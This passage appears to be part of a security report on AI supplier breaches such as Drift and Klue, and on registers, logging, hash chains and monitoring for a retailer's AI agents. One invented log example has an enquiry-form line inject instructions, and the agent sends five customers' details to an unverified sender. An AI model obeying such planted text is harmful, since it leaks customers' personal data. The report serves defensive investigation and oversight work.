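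Accounts differ on who discovered the Klue breach. *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, credits Klue, while Obsidian Security credits ReliaQuest. Klue's summary credits Salesforce. This is the most credible version, since Klue had no obvious reason to credit another company, and Salesforce also says its security teams detected the activity. ReliaQuest's report states only that ReliaQuest disclosed its findings to Klue before publishing them, which is compatible with Salesforce having been first.

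No customer in these accounts says it discovered the theft before an outsider raised the alarm, even though most of them are security companies. When CyberScoop reported on the Drift breach, nearly 40 companies had publicly disclosed involvement, and more than 20 of them were cybersecurity vendors. The retailer has fewer people to read logs than these companies do, so it would probably depend even more on an outside warning.

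The warning may also have to pass through several companies. ControlUp's *Klue Third-Party Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) includes an email that ControlUp, an affected Klue customer, sent to its own customers on 26 June, two weeks after the theft. If the retailer's marketing agency had used Klue, the retailer might not have heard any sooner.

### Contract terms that would have helped

Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire before the breach. A questionnaire covers how a supplier protects its systems, but a customer also needs to know what the supplier will do when that protection fails.

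The contract should set a notification deadline. If Salesloft had owed each customer a direct notice within 24 hours of discovery, Cloudflare would have heard by 21 August instead of 23 August. That would have been too late to stop the attackers from exporting Cloudflare's support cases, but Cloudflare could have started replacing the 104 access tokens in those cases, which were for its own services, two days earlier. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

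The deadline should start when the supplier suspects a breach, because confirming one can take weeks. Early notices will contain more errors, as Salesloft's did about the customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce. The contract can allow for this by requiring the supplier to send corrections and to separate what it has ruled out from what it has not yet checked.

The supplier should also tell each customer whether the attackers could have taken the customer's token and whether there is evidence that they used it. It does not have to publish a list of victims. Klue may not have been able to tell customers on 13 June whether there was evidence of use, because that evidence was in logs at Salesforce and other companies. It could more easily have told them which of their connections were at risk.

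To search its own logs, the customer needs technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses and the names of their software. Lists of these indicators help only with known attackers, and they can contain errors. Microsoft removed two addresses from its list after discovering that they belonged to a researcher. A list of the supplier's genuine addresses is more useful, because it lets the customer spot attackers nobody has identified yet. The supplier should provide that list at the start of the contract and update it whenever the addresses change.

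Okta requires its critical suppliers to let it retrieve security and activity logs automatically, with full context for each event. Some logs lack that context. Datadog notes that, for the same query, one type of Salesforce log records the internet address behind the request but not the software, while another records both. If only the supplier can retrieve certain logs, the contract should set a deadline for the supplier to provide them. Huntress warned that response times vary with the customer's support contract.

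A supplier can hand over only the records it has kept. The supplier of the retailer's scheduling agent deletes its records after thirty days. If thieves had first used that agent's token on 8 August, and the retailer had heard about it on 28 August, it would have had ten days to copy the records before the supplier began deleting the relevant ones. Salesloft's investigators had to look back much further, to March. Keeping records for a year would have covered the 151 days before discovery and left seven months for the investigation.

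The supplier should also revoke tokens as soon as it suspects theft, even though this interrupts the service, and delete them when a customer leaves. It may not be able to revoke every kind of credential. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other applications with API keys had to revoke those keys in the other applications. The contract should therefore state which credentials each side will revoke.

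### What a small customer can do alone

A mid-sized retailer will often have to accept a supplier's standard contract. Even Okta, a large customer with a security business of its own, says that some suppliers have not adopted the measures it considers essential. Notification terms also help only after the supplier discovers the breach, which took Salesloft five months. The same is true of laws in some places that require suppliers to report a breach whatever the contract says.

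The retailer has more influence before it buys. It can compare suppliers' standard terms and check whether each supplier publishes its internet addresses and lets customers download logs. If no supplier offers adequate terms, the retailer can still limit how much of its customer database it connects. A chat agent that only looks up orders should not have access to the whole customer list.

Okta could set up the restriction that protected it without a special contract with Salesloft, because Drift had published its addresses and Salesforce lets any customer limit a connection to approved ones. Many other products have no such setting. Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that these restrictions can take days or weeks of testing to set up. The retailer has only a few connections, so the work should be more manageable, but someone must update the settings whenever a supplier changes its addresses.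 The restriction also fails if the thief sends queries from the supplier's own servers.

A stronger protection, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, ties a token to the software that requested it, so a stolen copy does not work elsewhere. The retailer cannot introduce this alone because the software on both sides of the connection must support it.

Once the retailer knows which connections exist, it can revoke a tool's token in the customer database on the day it stops using the tool, without waiting for a supplier. It can also search its customer records for passwords and keys, remove them, and replace any that still work. An alert on unusual numbers of queries might catch a theft like the one at Klue.

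Outside warnings are often free. RH-ISAC, through which retailers and hospitality companies share security information, relayed the timeline and the attackers' methods in *Icarus Threat Group Claims Salesforce Data Theft in Klue Supply Chain Breach* (2026). Salesforce's *Security Advisories* list the dates on which it cut off Drift and then all of Salesloft's products. FINRA told brokerage firms to check whether they or their critical vendors used Klue, and the retailer could ask its marketing agency whether it did.

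A supplier's warning has to reach someone who recognises it, and the people who administer a marketing tool often work in marketing. On 20 August, a Drift administrator could have followed Salesloft's instructions, reconnected the tool in a few clicks and told nobody. The retailer can ask its marketing staff to forward every security notice and unexpected request to reconnect to whoever handles security. That person should ask the supplier what happened and save the available logs. If the connection involves Salesforce, the retailer can also open a support case with Salesforce, as Larsen and colleagues advised Drift's customers to do, and ask which queries the attackers ran.

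## Finding every AI tool, agent and connection in use

When a supplier announces a breach, the retailer needs to know whether it uses that supplier and what the supplier's software can reach. The retailer can look this up in an AI register, which lists an organisation's AI tools, agents and connections and the owner of each.

Suppose a marketing assistant at a retailer connected an AI tool to the customer database to sort customers into groups for a campaign. She tried it for a week and told nobody. Nobody else at the retailer knew to switch on detailed logging or save copies of any activity log the supplier kept. The database probably recorded the tool's queries, but nobody compared them with what the tool was supposed to do. Investigators looking for past compromises would request logs from the suppliers on the register, so they would not contact this one. They could truthfully report that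 they had found no compromise in the systems they searched, while a thief was still using the tool's token.

Shadow AI means AI tools that people use for work without their organisation's approval or knowledge. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* covers a warning published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 7 September 2026, which told security teams not to assume that they know about all the AI in use. The NCSC cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved.

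### What a register entry contains

The table shows a possible entry for the retailer's lead-handling agent.

| Field | Entry | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of sales operations, with a named deputy | Can say whether an unusual action was intended |
| Purpose | Replies to enquiries from prospective customers | Helps investigators recognise activity that does not belong |
| Supplier | Company name, security contact, known subcontractors | Links a breach notice to the agent |
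| Data reached | Names, contact details, orders and notes in the customer database | Sets an upper limit on what a thief could have taken through the agent |
| Tokens and permissions | Customer database: read records, add notes. Email system: send. Who approved each, and when | Shows what to revoke, and where |
| Log location | Activity log at the supplier; query log in the customer database; sent mail; how long each lasts | Shows which records to copy first |
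| Last review | 3 November 2026 | Gives the last date on which somebody confirmed the entry |
| Retirement date | 31 March 2027, when the contract ends | Reminds the owner to revoke the tokens |

The register needs a separate line for each connection. During the Drift breach, a register that listed only "Drift" would not have shown whether a company had connected the tool to Salesforce, to email or to both. The register should describe the tokens but not include the tokens themselves, because anyone who stole a register containing them could use them.

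The draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly recommends that inventories include AI models, APIs, keys, agents and data, along with their integrations and permissions. NIST wrote this recommendation for AI that defends networks, but it suits marketing AI just as well. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, which NIST was still working through in the spring of 2026, according to its *Discussion Essay* (2026).

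An organisation can also use its register to control access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or key not on the register. The retailer could do something similar in its customer database by letting only an administrator approve new connections, and only after they have been entered in the register. It would first have to find the existing connections, or it might cut off a tool that the sales team depends on.

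### Discovery methods and what they miss

**Lists of granted tokens** are the best place to start. The customer database, the email system and the shared file storage can normally show an administrator which outside applications hold a token. The marketing assistant's tool would appear in these lists, even though she stopped using it months ago. The lists do not include tools that staff use by copying and pasting, and an application's name may not show that it uses AI.

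**Sign-in records** show the outside services that employees open with their company account. They miss anything an employee opens with a personal account, such as a free chatbot that a copywriter already uses at home.

**Network records** show which services the company's computers contact. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes several gaps in these records. They do not show which program on a laptop opened an encrypted connection, they leave out laptops that are away from the company network, and an AI model that runs on the laptop itself may produce no outside traffic. Monitoring products also depend on catalogues of known services. Microsoft's product cannot discover applications outside its catalogue of more than 31,000. Once an employee has connected an online marketing tool to an online customer database, the two exchange data directly, without using the company's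 network.

Scanning laptops for installed products can miss a home-made agent, which may be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer or product name. Canale and Soulis built a free scanner that instead looks for programs connected to known AI services. On a single test computer, it detected all 12 of their simulated agents in most runs, but when an agent worked intermittently, each scan had only about a one-in-three chance of catching it. If hourly scans were independent, eight of them would have a 96% chance of catching such an agent. An agent that runs for a few seconds a day would usually escape. Detecting agents by behaviour alone causes false alarms, as two simple rules that ignored which service a program contacted also flagged every harmless script that behaved like an agent.

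**Spending records**, such as invoices, card statements and expense claims, reveal subscriptions that a department bought for itself. They don't show tools that the retailer's marketing agency pays for, or free tools, which are common. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 70% of employees who used AI at work chose free public tools and 42% chose tools their employer provided.

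**Staff declarations** can fill many of these gaps, if people are willing to answer. In the same survey, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* suggests that some people see using AI as cheating or fear looking lazy. *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023), a post by an NCSC researcher, warns that if an employer punishes one person for using an unapproved tool, colleagues will keep quiet about theirs. The retailer could therefore promise not to punish anyone for what they declare. It should also ask which tools people use to write, translate or answer customers, since an employee may not think of a grammar checker as AI.

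**AI features inside existing software** need a separate check, because nobody has to buy, install or connect anything new. According to NIST's draft, these features make it harder to keep an inventory current and are not always easy to identify in purchased products. If the retailer's email platform adds an assistant that reads customers' replies and suggests answers, the token, invoice and web address all stay the same. Somebody has to go through the list of purchased software, check the administrator settings and release notes, and ask suppliers what they have switched on. This check will miss features that a supplier has not announced.

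The retailer has to repeat these checks because staff and suppliers keep adding tools, but it can automate some of the work. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly compares activity records from monitoring platforms with the register. When it finds an unknown system, it adds an entry marked as pending review and creates a task for an administrator. It also saves the result of every check, including those that find nothing new, which could later help to show when a tool was added. The program finds only systems whose activity already reaches one of those platforms, so it would probably have missed the marketing assistant's tool.

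### Estimating how many tools remain unseen

Confidence is a poor guide to whether a register is complete. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey in which 68% of respondents had high confidence in their view of their AI agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about within the past year. These shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have been in both groups. Half had found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments, and 40% in online business software with built-in automation, the category closest to marketing tools.

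The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's researchers analysed the answers. In its press release, the Alliance (2026) says that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. This overstates the answers, because an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown. A discovery may be a good sign, as it shows that somebody looked. The other 18% may have complete registers or may never have searched.

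*Most firms hit by AI security incidents, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 750 business leaders by AvePoint, a data-management software company. The share who could not determine whether employees were using unauthorised generative AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year. Employees' AI use may have become harder to monitor, or more leaders may have realised how little of it they could see.

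Capture-recapture, which biologists developed to count fish and birds, uses the overlap between two searches to give a rough estimate of how many items both missed. Suppose the retailer searches every department and finds 40 AI tools in its token lists and 30 in its spending records, with 24 in both. The token lists therefore contain 24 of the 30 tools in the spending records, or 80%. If they also contain 80% of all the tools in the company, the total is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, 40 × 30 ÷ 24, gives the same result, and Zult et al. call this the standard Petersen formula. The two searches together found 46 different tools (40 + 30 − 24), so about four remain unseen.

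Chance matters when the numbers are this small. *Two-Way Capture-Recapture Methods with Emphasis on the Bootstrap* uses a variant called the Chapman estimator, which researchers often apply to hidden populations such as heroin users. For the retailer it also gives a total of about 50, with a 95% confidence interval whose upper limit is about 55. So there could be anywhere from zero to nine unseen tools, even if the method's assumptions hold.

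The most doubtful assumption is that the two searches are independent, meaning that a tool on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Token lists and spending records both tend to include established tools that a department pays for and connects to company data. If the retailer has 70 tools, and 20 of them are free chatbots that staff open with personal accounts, neither search can find those 20. The counts are still 40, 30 and 24, so the formula still gives 50, and the retailer would estimate that it had missed four tools when it had missed 24.

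HRDAG (2015), a group that estimates deaths in armed conflicts from incomplete lists of victims, explains that this kind of dependence makes the estimate too low. The group has found such dependence in most pairs of lists. It proposes a correction that gives a range of estimates, based on how strongly lists overlapped in similar projects. The retailer has no similar projects to use, but it can try different assumptions. If being on one list triples a tool's odds of being on the other, the estimate of unseen tools also triples, from four to 12.

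Searches that fail in different ways give a better estimate. The retailer could compare its token lists with staff declarations, which can include free tools. However, if staff mostly declare free tools and leave out the ones the company pays for, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Somebody may also count one tool as two if it appears under the supplier's name on an invoice and the product's name in the token list. Missing six of the 24 matches this way would raise the estimate from 50 to 67.

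The estimate also gives every tool equal weight, although an unseen tool with access to the customer database matters far more than an unseen grammar checker. Token lists are best at finding tools with that kind of access, so a register can miss many chatbots and still include most of the connections a thief would want.

### Retiring agents and tools

An organisation does not have to remove every unapproved tool it finds. Canale and Soulis cite a study of 27 unapproved systems, which companies phased out, replaced or brought under proper management after finding them. If the marketing assistant's tool is useful, the retailer can approve it, give it an owner and reduce its access.

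Unless a company regularly retires tools, the number in use keeps rising until as many disappear each month as staff add. In a simple model by Canale and Soulis, staff add tools at a steady rate and a fixed share disappears each month. If the retailer's staff add two a month and 4% disappear, the number settles at 50, because 4% of 50 is two. If 10% disappeared, it would settle at 20. AI agents could break this balance, because they can write scripts and automations that use AI to create more. If these multiply faster than the company retires them, the number grows exponentially. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how fast they multiply, so it is unclear whether this is happening anywhere. Their model also counts an abandoned tool as gone, although its token may still work.

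Most companies retire AI agents less thoroughly than they approve them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 59% clearly documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. An unused agent attracts little attention, and its credentials can stay valid for years. Attackers got into Klue through one such credential, left over from an abandoned pilot.

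Retiring the lead-handling agent takes more than cancelling its subscription. Its owner should first download the activity log, which the supplier may delete when the contract ends. An administrator should then revoke the agent's tokens in the customer database and the email system, and delete any accounts or API keys that staff created for it. A week later, somebody should check that the agent no longer appears in the token lists and that nothing has logged in under its name. Later attempts to use the old token would suggest that a forgotten automation still relies on it or that someone has stolen it.

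The retailer should keep the register entry and mark it as retired. A breach can affect former customers, as SpyCloud's case showed, and the supplier may announce it long after those customers have left. The old entry would show what the agent could reach, when its access ended and where the retailer stored the logs.

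## What to record and how to keep the records

An investigator can use the register to find the lead-handling agent's logs. The logs are useful only if they are detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did, and if they still exist, unaltered, when the investigator needs them.

### The fields of one record

On the morning of 18 November 2026, someone fills in the retailer's enquiry form to ask about a bulk order of towels. The message includes a line telling the agent to add the five newest customers' details to its reply, and the agent does so. A complete record of this invented interaction might look like this.

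| Field | Sample entry | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID | lead-58213 | Which records in other systems belong to this enquiry |
| Time | 18 November 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:31 UTC | When the agent acted |
| Source | Web form; sender gave the address j.moran@example.com, which nobody verified | Who or what started the interaction |
| Agent | Lead-handling agent, version 3.2, using token no. 17 | Which agent acted, and with which permissions |
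| Model and prompt | Model name reported by the supplier; system prompt version 14 | Whether the model or the standing instructions had changed |
| Input | Full text of the enquiry, including the extra line | Whether someone attempted prompt injection |
| Documents retrieved | Trade price list, version of 2 November | Whether an instruction could have come from somewhere else |
| Tools called, with arguments | Find customer: j.moran@example.com. List customers: newest first, limit 5. Send email: j.moran@example.com | What the agent tried to do |
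| Data returned | First search: no match. Second search: customers 90417 to 90421, with names, email addresses and phone numbers | Whose data the agent obtained |
| Output | Full text of the email | What left the company |
| Approval | None; the settings do not require it for replies | Whether a person could have stopped the email |

The arguments of a tool call are the values the agent supplies, such as the address to search for. Here they are the clearest evidence of the attack apart from the enquiry itself, because answering a question about towels does not require a list of new customers.

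The data a search returned can be hard to reconstruct later. If the log contained only the arguments, rerunning the search in January would return the five newest customers as of January. The retailer would have to work out from account creation dates who the newest customers were on 18 November, and some of them might have closed their accounts since.

Recording the prompt version as 14 helps only if the retailer has kept the text of that version. As in the register, the record should identify the token by a number and never contain the token itself. Asking the agent why it listed five customers would not make up for a missing field, because the model would produce a plausible explanation whether or not it had any record of the event.

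Failed and refused actions belong in the log too, since they left visible traces in both the Klue and the Drift breaches.

The most useful fields to record vary between the retailer's systems. For the copywriting assistant, the retrieved documents matter most because they show which version of the style rules the assistant used for a draft. For the agent that buys advertising, an investigator would look first at the amounts, recipients and approvals.

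### Joining records from different systems

Usually, no single company holds all these fields. The retailer's website receives the enquiry, the agent's supplier has the prompt and the tool calls, and the customer database logs the searches. The supplier may also rent its model from another company, which keeps its own logs.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists "fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure" as a barrier to monitoring AI. According to one of the papers, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. Practitioners and researchers reported the problem of fragmented logging, but NIST did not measure how common it is.

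A shared identifier makes the fragments much easier to put back together. In the example, the website creates the ID "lead-58213" when the form arrives and passes it to the agent. The agent's software writes the ID into its own log and attaches it to every database search and email. An investigator can then search all the logs for that ID and sort the results by time.

Without the ID, the investigator would have to match records by time, which often fails on a busy system. If 1,000 enquiries arrive at random over a ten-hour day and the agent spends 24 seconds on each, there is a 49% chance that it is also working on another enquiry when it makes a given search. With 3,000 enquiries a day, as in the November sales, the chance rises to 86%. Matching fails even more often if the clocks differ by a few seconds.

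The conversation ID also helps to expose stolen tokens. A thief who queries the customer database directly will probably send no ID, or one that matches no enquiry. If the thief copied a genuine ID, the database would record searches under that conversation that are missing from the agent's own log. This works only if the database can store the ID with each query. If it cannot, the supplier's log should at least contain the database's own number for each request.

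OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software activity records, has drafted field names for this purpose. A "span" is its term for the record of a single step, such as a call to a model. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation ID, and an ID for the collection of documents or data the agent used. The collection's ID should be the one the AI system uses, which may differ from the database or folder name, so the register should list both.

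OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls to models and tools, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. A difference between the two, or a change in the model that answered, could explain why the chat agent suddenly interprets the returns policy differently. Each tool call can have its own ID, so an investigator can tell which result belongs to which search. The field for the AI provider is less reliable, because software can reach several companies' models through the same interface and may record the wrong company.

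By default, software that follows these conventions leaves out much of the sample record. OpenTelemetry makes the system prompt, the input, the output, and the arguments and results of tool calls optional. Without them, the retailer would know that its agent had called a tool named "List customers" at 09:14, but not how many customers it asked for, whose details it received or what it wrote in the email. OpenTelemetry's stated reasons for the default are high storage costs, regulatory requirements and the need for separate access controls. There is also no tool-call field for a person's approval, so the retailer or its supplier would have to add one.

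When one agent gives work to another, the log needs a link between them. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal from the developers of the website software Drupal, describes a system that already recorded everything needed to follow a conversation through an agent and its sub-agents. However, it stored the links in free-form tags with names the developers had made up, so any other program had to know those names to follow them. The proposal would put the conversation's ID in OpenTelemetry's standard field instead. A link to the calling agent would also have helped an investigator follow the attack in AppOmni's ServiceNow test.

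The conventions are still unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the AI software company TrueFoundry. Field names may therefore change, and a search that uses the old names could miss newer records. The retailer cannot add OpenTelemetry to a supplier's product, but it can ask whether the product exports records in this format, which version it uses, and whether the optional content is switched on.

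### What suppliers record, and at what price

Microsoft and Salesforce both log what their AI agents do, but the detail and the retention period depend on the customer's licence and settings. In 2025, Microsoft's audit log showed who had used its Copilot assistant, when, and which files Copilot had drawn on. Microsoft stored the text of requests and replies separately from the audit log. It kept audit records for 180 days under the standard licence. Under the premium licence, it kept records of email, files and sign-ins for a year, and administrators could set longer periods for other activity. Copilot Studio kept conversation transcripts for 30 days unless an administrator extended the period.

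At that time, Salesforce gave most business customers a few types of event log at no extra charge and kept them for one day. More detailed logs, including query logs, required its paid event monitoring. Customers could also keep the prompts and replies of their Agentforce agents, but an administrator had to switch this on. Suppliers change such terms often, so the retailer should check its settings at each register review and run a test enquiry to see what appears in the log.

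Researchers have occasionally found that an AI assistant could read a file without creating the expected audit entry. An investigator should therefore compare the agent's log with the log of the database or file store it used, if both exist.

An intrusion in 2023 showed how much can depend on the licence tier. A hacking group linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge access tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, published its findings on the case in 2024.

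The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June 2023, about a month after it began, and Microsoft learned of it from the department. The department paid for Microsoft's premium audit logs, which recorded each time someone accessed an item in a mailbox, and its staff had written a rule to flag unusual access. Victims on the standard tier did not have those records, so they could not have found the intrusion in the same way.

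In July 2023, after criticism that it charged extra for essential security records, Microsoft announced that standard customers would get detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no additional cost. It also raised their default log retention period from 90 to 180 days. US federal agencies began receiving the expanded logs in February 2024, whatever their licence tier.

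A record of successful logins alone would have helped little, as with the stolen tokens at Drift and Klue. The retailer should therefore ask whether its licence covers records of what an application read, as well as when it connected.

### Storage, analysis and privacy

The basic records are cheap to store, since an ordinary laptop could hold decades of them. If each of the retailer's 200,000 monthly interactions takes up 8 kilobytes, or about 1,300 words of plain text, the records amount to 1.6 gigabytes a month and 19.2 gigabytes a year.

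A full trace, with the complete input and output of every step of an agent's work, takes up much more space. A model typically retains nothing from earlier calls, so the agent's software sends it the whole history each time. Suppose the agent calls the model five times for each enquiry. The first input is 20 kilobytes, including the system prompt and tool descriptions, and each later input adds 10 kilobytes of search results and documents. The five inputs total 200 kilobytes (20 + 30 + 40 + 50 + 60). If every interaction were like this, the retailer would accumulate 40 gigabytes a month and 480 a year, 25 times as much as before.

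Most of that is repetition, because the fifth input contains all the text of the first four. Storing each piece of text only once would reduce the total to 60 kilobytes per interaction, or 12 gigabytes a month.

Even the full traces would cost little to store. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, a year's worth would cost about $10 a month. Loading each month's 40 gigabytes into a log-analysis service that charges $3 per gigabyte would cost $120. If an employee read 1% of the interactions and spent two minutes on each, that would take 67 hours a month, or about $2,700 at $40 an hour. Participants in NIST's workshops similarly told Rao and colleagues that costs rise when monitoring requires a person, and that long agent tasks especially strain resources.

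Some companies save money by keeping only a random sample of traces. This may be enough for measuring speed or error rates, but it is risky for security. With a 10% sample, the retailer would have a one-in-ten chance of keeping the trace of a single successful prompt injection. If an attack were spread over 20 interactions, the retailer would have an 88% chance of keeping at least one of the traces, but it still would not know whose data was in the discarded ones. OpenTelemetry allows software to save the content of every interaction separately, even if it keeps only a sample of the traces.

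The risk to privacy may be the largest drawback of full logs, although it is hard to put a price on. Shoppers type addresses, health details and sometimes card numbers into chat windows, and a full log copies all of it. The Drift thieves searched customers' data for passwords and keys, and thieves could search conversation logs in the same way.

OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems store the content separately if it is sensitive or large, and keep only a reference to it in the main log. An analyst at the retailer could then see that the lead-handling agent had made an unusual search, but would need a second permission to read the customer's message. The log would show who had opened the message.

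The retailer could also mask personal details before saving a record, but masking can destroy evidence. If the software replaced every email address with "[email]", nobody could tell from the record whether the agent had replied to the customer or to a thief. Replacing each address with a consistent code would preserve the difference, and a few authorised people could keep the key to the codes. But codes do not make a log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could help outsiders identify a user, even when the user's ID revealed nothing.

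A supplier's activity logs may contain personal data that it cannot legally share without consent, and its promises to other business customers may prevent it from sharing their records, according to another paper that Rao and colleagues discuss. A supplier that keeps each customer's records separate can respond to a request more quickly because it does not have to remove other companies' data first.

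The retention period should be longer than the time an intruder might go unnoticed. Drift's attackers had been inside Salesloft's systems for 151 days before the discovery, and BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average. Keeping records for 15 months would cover a BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length and leave the retailer about two months to investigate, although many of those intrusions would have lasted longer. At 1.6 gigabytes a month, these records would take up 24 gigabytes. Privacy law may require the retailer to delete personal content sooner. It could then delete the messages but keep the times, IDs and tool names.

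The supplier of the scheduling agent deletes its records after thirty days, so the retailer has to make its own copies. Copying them on the first of each month would leave gaps, because in a month with 31 days the supplier would delete the earliest records before the next copy. Weekly copying would avoid this and leave time to repeat a failed transfer. Somebody should also compare the number of records copied with the number of emails and purchases, since an automatic transfer can stop working without anyone noticing.

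### Detecting changes to the records

An intruder with access to a log can delete evidence of the intrusion. One common protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data, and in a chain, each record's hash also depends on the previous record's hash. Changing an old record therefore changes every later hash.

The table shows a chain of three records with a toy hash simple enough to check by hand. The program multiplies the previous hash by three, adds the number of customers the agent looked up, and keeps the last two digits. It starts from 50.

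| Record | Customers looked up | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 × 50 + 1 = 151 | 51 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 × 51 + 40 = 193 | 93 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 × 93 + 1 = 280 | 80 |

The second record shows that a thief copied 40 customers' data, and the thief now changes the 40 to a 1. When the retailer recalculates that record's hash, it gets 54 instead of 93, so it knows something is wrong. If the thief also replaces the 93 with 54, the third record's hash no longer matches, because it should now be 63 instead of 80. Deleting the second record would also break the chain.

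A thief who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, and the chain will look intact. To detect this, the retailer needs a copy of the latest hash somewhere the thief cannot reach. If it saved the number 80 in a separate account, a rewritten chain whose last hash is 63 would not match. The copy also helps if a thief deletes the last few records, because the remaining chain would look complete on its own. Records added after the last saved hash are not protected in this way, so the retailer should save the latest hash often.

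Real systems calculate the hash from the whole record and use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible results instead of 100. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different record with the same SHA-256 hash.

The VeritasChain Standards Organization promotes a framework for AI records that combines chains of SHA-256 hashes, digital signatures that show who issued each record, and outside logs that can be added to but not changed. The organisation goes too far when it asserts in its press release that current logging practices give no cryptographic guarantee against tampering. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs activity in cloud accounts, has offered chained hashes for years.

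A chain can show that nobody changed a record after it entered the log, but not that the record was true or complete to begin with. If the thief uses the lead-handling agent's token from another computer, the agent's own log will have an intact chain and no trace of the theft. Likewise, an intruder at a supplier could alter the supplier's records before the retailer makes its weekly copy, which is when the retailer's chain begins.

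A hash chain can reveal that an intruder deleted records, but it cannot restore them. Cloudflare could reconstruct the Drift theft only because its logs had survived. To protect its logs, the retailer could send them to a separate account that the marketing agents and their administrators cannot change. The software that writes the logs would have permission to add records but not to edit or delete them. Many storage services also offer a retention lock, which prevents even an administrator from deleting a file before a set date.

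Locked records can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data deleted. To address this, the retailer can encrypt each customer's messages with a separate key, keep the keys outside the locked storage, and calculate the chain from the encrypted text. When a customer asks for deletion, the retailer destroys that customer's key, which makes the messages unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The VeritasChain Standards Organization describes this technique, known as crypto-shredding, as compatible with the EU's data protection law, but the retailer should get legal advice before relying on it. It should also require a second person to approve destroying a key, because an intruder could otherwise destroy evidence the same way.

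### Standards for AI logging

An international standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970, is nearly finished. National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. A catalogue entry for the European version, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives a publication date of 14 June 2027.

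The draft sets requirements for what to log, when to log it, and who may access the logs. It lists three kinds of events that should trigger a log entry: events in ordinary operation, such as a user's request, a software error or a potential attack; events found by automated monitoring, such as a change in the model's behaviour; and interventions by a person. The draft also has a section on checking the logging software for anomalies. This matters because a log that has stopped recording can look much like one from a week with little activity.

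According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. This fits the Agentforce flaws, where the later attack would have left traces in a different log from ForcedLeak. The retailer could review its list of fields whenever researchers publish a new kind of attack on a system like its own. Logging can also slow an AI system and raise its costs, according to the draft.

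A second standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), is at an earlier stage. This European draft on logging went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, from the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that the draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to support the EU AI Act. The draft covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events the organisation using an AI system should monitor, and what the supplier's instructions should explain about logging.

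Neither document contains a finished standard that the retailer could demand in a contract. The retailer can still attach the sample record to a purchasing questionnaire and ask each supplier which of those fields its product logs, how long it keeps the logs, and whether customers can export them without paying for a higher tier.

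## Monitoring for signs of compromise

Monitoring compares new log records with a system's normal behaviour and alerts someone when they differ. The baseline is the measured range of normal behaviour, and the threshold is how far activity can move from it before triggering an alert. A threshold close to the baseline finds more compromises but also flags more harmless events.

Suppose ordinary activity exceeds each of the retailer's thresholds on one day in 100. One measure then causes three or four false alerts a year, but 40 cause 146, or nearly three a week. The retailer is therefore better off with a few rules that suit its systems. The table gives an invented example for each of four kinds of signal.

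| Signal | Rule | Baseline | Threshold | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each hour, compare customer lookups made with the lead-handling agent's token with the number of enquiries | At most 1.1 lookups per enquiry, or 30 extra lookups in the busiest hour | 50 extra lookups in an hour | The supplier reprocesses enquiries after an outage; staff use the agent to clean up duplicate records |
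| Actions | Compare every tool the lead-handling agent calls with the tools it normally uses | Three tools in eight weeks: find a customer, add a note, email the enquirer | One call to any other tool | A supplier's update adds or renames a tool |
| Content | Compare every link and discount code in the chat agent's replies with approved lists | Nine web domains and six current codes | One reply containing anything else | Marketing launches a code before updating the list; a delivery company changes its tracking links |
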